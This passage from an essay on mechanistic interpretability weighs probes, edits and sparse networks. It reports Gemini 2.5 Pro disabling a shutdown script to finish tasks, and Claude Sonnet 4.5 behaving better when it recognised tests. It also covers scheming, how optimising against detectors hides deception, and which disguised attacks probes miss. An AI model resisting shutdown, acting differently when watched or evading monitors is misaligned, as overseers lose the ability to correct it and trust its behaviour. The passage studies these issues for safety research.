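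Their point about rare cases is harder to answer, but it also applies to top-down explanations, since a large-scale pattern leaves out exceptions too. Self-repair would produce the same result with the missing layers, and layers are too coarse to be the parts of most mechanisms anyway.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units. They report using it to make models more honest and to make them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses. This method does not try to localise functions in neurons and circuits, but it relies heavily on separability. Making a model unlearn how to build a weapon is useful only if the model can still answer ordinary chemistry questions. In this respect, the top-down programme needs a network to be more separable than a watchmaker needs a watch to be.

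Some of the field's leading researchers have also stopped trying to recover full algorithms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it had been disappointed by progress towards reverse engineering, including its own. Most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. The team now picks a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for a safety goal, and tries the simplest methods on it first. The team doesn't claim that full reverse engineering is impossible, or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

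Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of his two main reasons is that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming (hiding aims its developers would reject). The other is that developers who don't know why a safety measure works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

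Gao also thinks researchers are making progress. The 2022 circuit for choosing names in GPT-2 small consisted of whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours that he considers about as complex with half a dozen channels and neurons, though in networks trained to have simple circuits, which he accepts makes the comparison harder. A sceptic could cite his point that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones.

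Others reply that researchers can reach large-scale patterns from the bottom up. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about interpretability, describes how studying small circuits in vision models led researchers to discover motifs that recur throughout a network. It acknowledges that superposition has made similar structure much harder to find in language models. If the bottom-up approach also worked in language models, choosing between it and a top-down approach would mostly be a matter of where to begin.

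### Explaining one output and predicting others

People can understand an explanation of a single output only if few parts of the network mattered for it, a condition called input sparsity. This condition may hold less well than a neat diagram suggests. For instance, even 150 pieces of a model's weights only partly explained why it followed "The princess lost" with "her".

If the parts interact strongly, a researcher can list which ones contributed but can't say how much each one contributed, because the effects of removing parts one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together. The explanation doesn't need everyday vocabulary, because it can refer to features that have no ordinary name.

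Some outputs can be explained without studying the network's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was treating the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown as conflicting. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This explanation doesn't depend on any of the five claims. It identifies a prompt change that removes the behaviour, which was what the team wanted to know, but it doesn't show how the network weighs one instruction against another.

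Predicting a model's behaviour can also work without the five claims, because past behaviour is often a good guide to future behaviour. Knowing the mechanism helps most with failures that nobody has thought to test for. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give the best example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small networks on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. One network had to close a list with one bracket if it was flat and two if it was nested. They found that the network used an attention head to average a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier text, then checked whether the average was high enough.

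An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. A tester who didn't know the mechanism could have found these failures only by happening to try the right inputs.

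The lack of a unique explanation can matter for prediction, because two explanations may agree on every input tested so far and disagree on the next one. For example, the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small would probably disagree with another explanation if both names occurred equally often.

### Detecting a state

Detection needs neither separability nor uniqueness, because a probe only reads activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested how well they worked in practice. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

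Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model judge each request. The table compares three of the detectors.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed in long conversations | Attacks missed when disguised as stories |
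|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| The researchers' selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short malicious request barely changes the score when it sits among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The selected probe solves that problem by scoring ten tokens at a time and using the highest score, even though Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. It still misses many disguised attacks. The researchers got the best results by sending the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain to a language model. This gave a lower overall error than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

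The Google DeepMind team reports that probes built on sparse autoencoder features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted that they would. A better division of the network into parts might be expected to produce better detectors.

These probes look for a property of the prompt, and experts can label prompts as malicious or harmless. Deception is harder to probe for because researchers rarely know when a model is deceiving anyone, so they lack reliable examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but fail on real strategic deception. A general detector would work only if deceptive episodes had something in common that a probe could read, which is a form of psychological correspondence. If they don't, researchers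 can still build detectors for narrower things, such as false answers to questions the model usually gets right.

A detector may stop working because a network's activations can change while its behaviour stays the same. One reply to Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that optimising a model against a detector's signal rewards changes that hide the state it detects, as well as changes that remove that state.

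### Editing one behaviour alone

Editing one behaviour without changing the others requires separability by definition. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* lists "surgical edits" among the capabilities the company is working towards. The best evidence that such edits are possible comes from narrow cases, such as swapping the completions of two memorised lines of Python.

Anthropic used a temporary edit while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Google DeepMind team, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%.

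How much we can learn from this result depends on how separable that direction was. If subtracting it also weakened the model's general caution, some of the 8% would be damage from the edit, and the unedited model might behave better than the figure suggests. Subtracting other directions of the same size is a useful comparison, because if the rise appeared with those too, it would have little to do with recognising tests. But the edit didn't require dividing up the rest of the network. Sparse autoencoders, which attempt such a division, were no better at finding a direction to subtract.

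Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, call this controllability, meaning reliable and targeted changes to behaviour without an understanding of the mechanism. They describe it as weaker than interpretability and easier to achieve. It requires less understanding but just as much separability, because a change is targeted only if it leaves other behaviour alone. If no change can do that, a developer has to decide how much damage to other behaviour she can accept, or leave the model unchanged and block the unwanted behaviour with an external monitor.

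### Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent

A researcher can show that a mechanism exists by finding it once, but to rule one out she has to account for the whole network, and none of the five claims guarantees that she can. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition missed much of what their model had learned late in training. A dangerous behaviour that occurs on one input in a million could easily be among the things it missed.

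Even a complete list of a network's parts might not be enough to detect deception. Several harmless-looking parts may produce deception together although none is labelled "deception", just as a firm's accounts by department can have no line for entertainment although every department takes clients to dinner. Someone looking for deception would also have to know how the parts combine and recognise deception in whatever form it took.

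A reply to Gao's post makes the related objection that answering even one question about a network with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would make the answer wrong. The commenter once hoped rougher arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and heads that work against the task. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, similarly says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he can't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the "robust guarantees" some people want.

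Testing can still put an upper limit on how common a behaviour is. If a model shows no sign of it on 30,000 randomly chosen inputs of one kind, we can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than about one in 10,000 inputs of that kind. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of input, and Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test. Developers can also search for dangerous mechanisms that they already know how to describe. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse network to imitate a large model only on an important topic, such as deception or refusal. The sparse network might provide useful evidence for a safety argument, but it wouldn't cover a trigger outside the chosen topic.

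### Ascribing beliefs and goals

Philosophers who think a belief must be an inner representation need psychological correspondence before they can say that a model has beliefs, while interpretationists need only the right behaviour. Separability matters less than either side might expect, because people also gain and lose beliefs in small clusters.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model can't settle the question without much richer evidence about what it does. Their argument about beliefs can be put as follows:

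1. Researchers who think a state is a belief compare it with a list of features that beliefs have, such as accuracy, coherence and use.
2. Other mental states can have all the features on the list. One is acceptance, in which a person acts on a claim that she may not believe.
3. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another.
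4. To tell them apart, researchers must observe the system while the stakes and the evidence vary.

Therefore a probe that succeeds on a set of labelled sentences doesn't show that the model believes them.

A barrister, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. What she says in court would fit either acceptance or belief, but she might refuse to lend him money afterwards. Friedman and Duede want researchers to look for the same kind of difference in models by varying their instructions, prompts, tools and how much of the conversation they can see.

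Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may select "hat" as the last word while the alternative "cat" still influences how it writes the line. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to "hat" in the way that an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B in mind and carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. It is hard to know which description fits the model without seeing what it does when a plan fails.

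The argument about mechanisms is borrowed from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and researchers had mapped how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, the researchers learned that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover less of the body. When they tested these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that their earlier experiments had missed.

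Most interpretability experiments already measure behaviour, since researchers need to see what the network gets wrong after an ablation to interpret it. The complaint is fairer about the range of behaviour they cover. The standard work on name completion, for example, used sentences built from a few templates. The argument about beliefs is also sound, but it supports testing probes in more varied conditions rather than abandoning them. A researcher could raise the stakes described in a prompt, keep the evidence fixed and see whether the probe's reading changes.

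Friedman and Duede recognise that behavioural evidence has its own weakness, because a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. The results of Anthropic's behavioural tests of Sonnet 4.5 were reassuring until researchers intervened on the model's activations, but the 8% they then found was also a measurement of behaviour. When a model can recognise tests, researchers may need both behavioural and mechanistic evidence to ascribe a goal to it.

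### Building separability in

Since separability is useful for editing, developers could try to build networks that have it. Gao and colleagues came closest with their weight-sparse transformers. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

The networks were tested on 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers. At the same overall prediction error, the circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense network. One circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, needs only nine connections. Removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

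A small circuit isn't necessarily separable. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve different functions, which removing the components would also disrupt.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense one of similar ability. Better software might reduce the gap, but they don't expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they have had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

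Seet and colleagues instead propose architectures and hardware that discourage long-range connections. They follow the example of the generalised additive model, a statistical method that computes a separate function of each input and adds up the results. This makes each input's contribution easy to isolate, but it ignores interactions between inputs. Ten inputs have 1,013 possible interactions among two or more of them, and including them all would make the model as hard to interpret as a neural network. Seet and colleagues want to include only the interactions that improve predictions enough to justify the loss of clarity.

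They argue largely by analogy. The closest experiment they cite, by Liu and colleagues, penalised connections between distant neurons during training. The networks became more modular and lost only a little performance. But the tasks were all small, so nobody can infer from them how much performance a localised language model would lose.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how differently sparse and dense networks are organised. They set nonzero weights to zero one at a time, noted where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%. They then applied a stricter version of the test to new text.

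| Network | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on stories have the same architecture, but training forced most of the weights to zero in only one of them. This constraint made a surviving weight about six times as likely to have a function that someone could describe. A sparse network's tidy structure therefore comes largely from its training. Ordinary training has no such constraint, so a dense network may spread the same task over many shared weights.

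The low figures for dense networks show that single weights are poor units for analyzing them, which most researchers already believed. These networks could still have separable mechanisms, because a test of single weights would miss functions that occupy directions or larger pieces of the weights.

There is some evidence that sparse and dense networks work alike. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, but they could fail for a different reason, since many methods of counting brackets might break down on a long list. For a more direct comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translated the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output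 the other mark. An edit on a different task had a weaker effect.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They had trained the sparse network to match this dense one, so the experiment provides little evidence about sparse networks trained by themselves. The experiment also shows only that the translated change had the intended effect. To learn whether the dense network has a separable mechanism for quotation marks, they would have to remove the corresponding direction from it and check what else it could no longer do.
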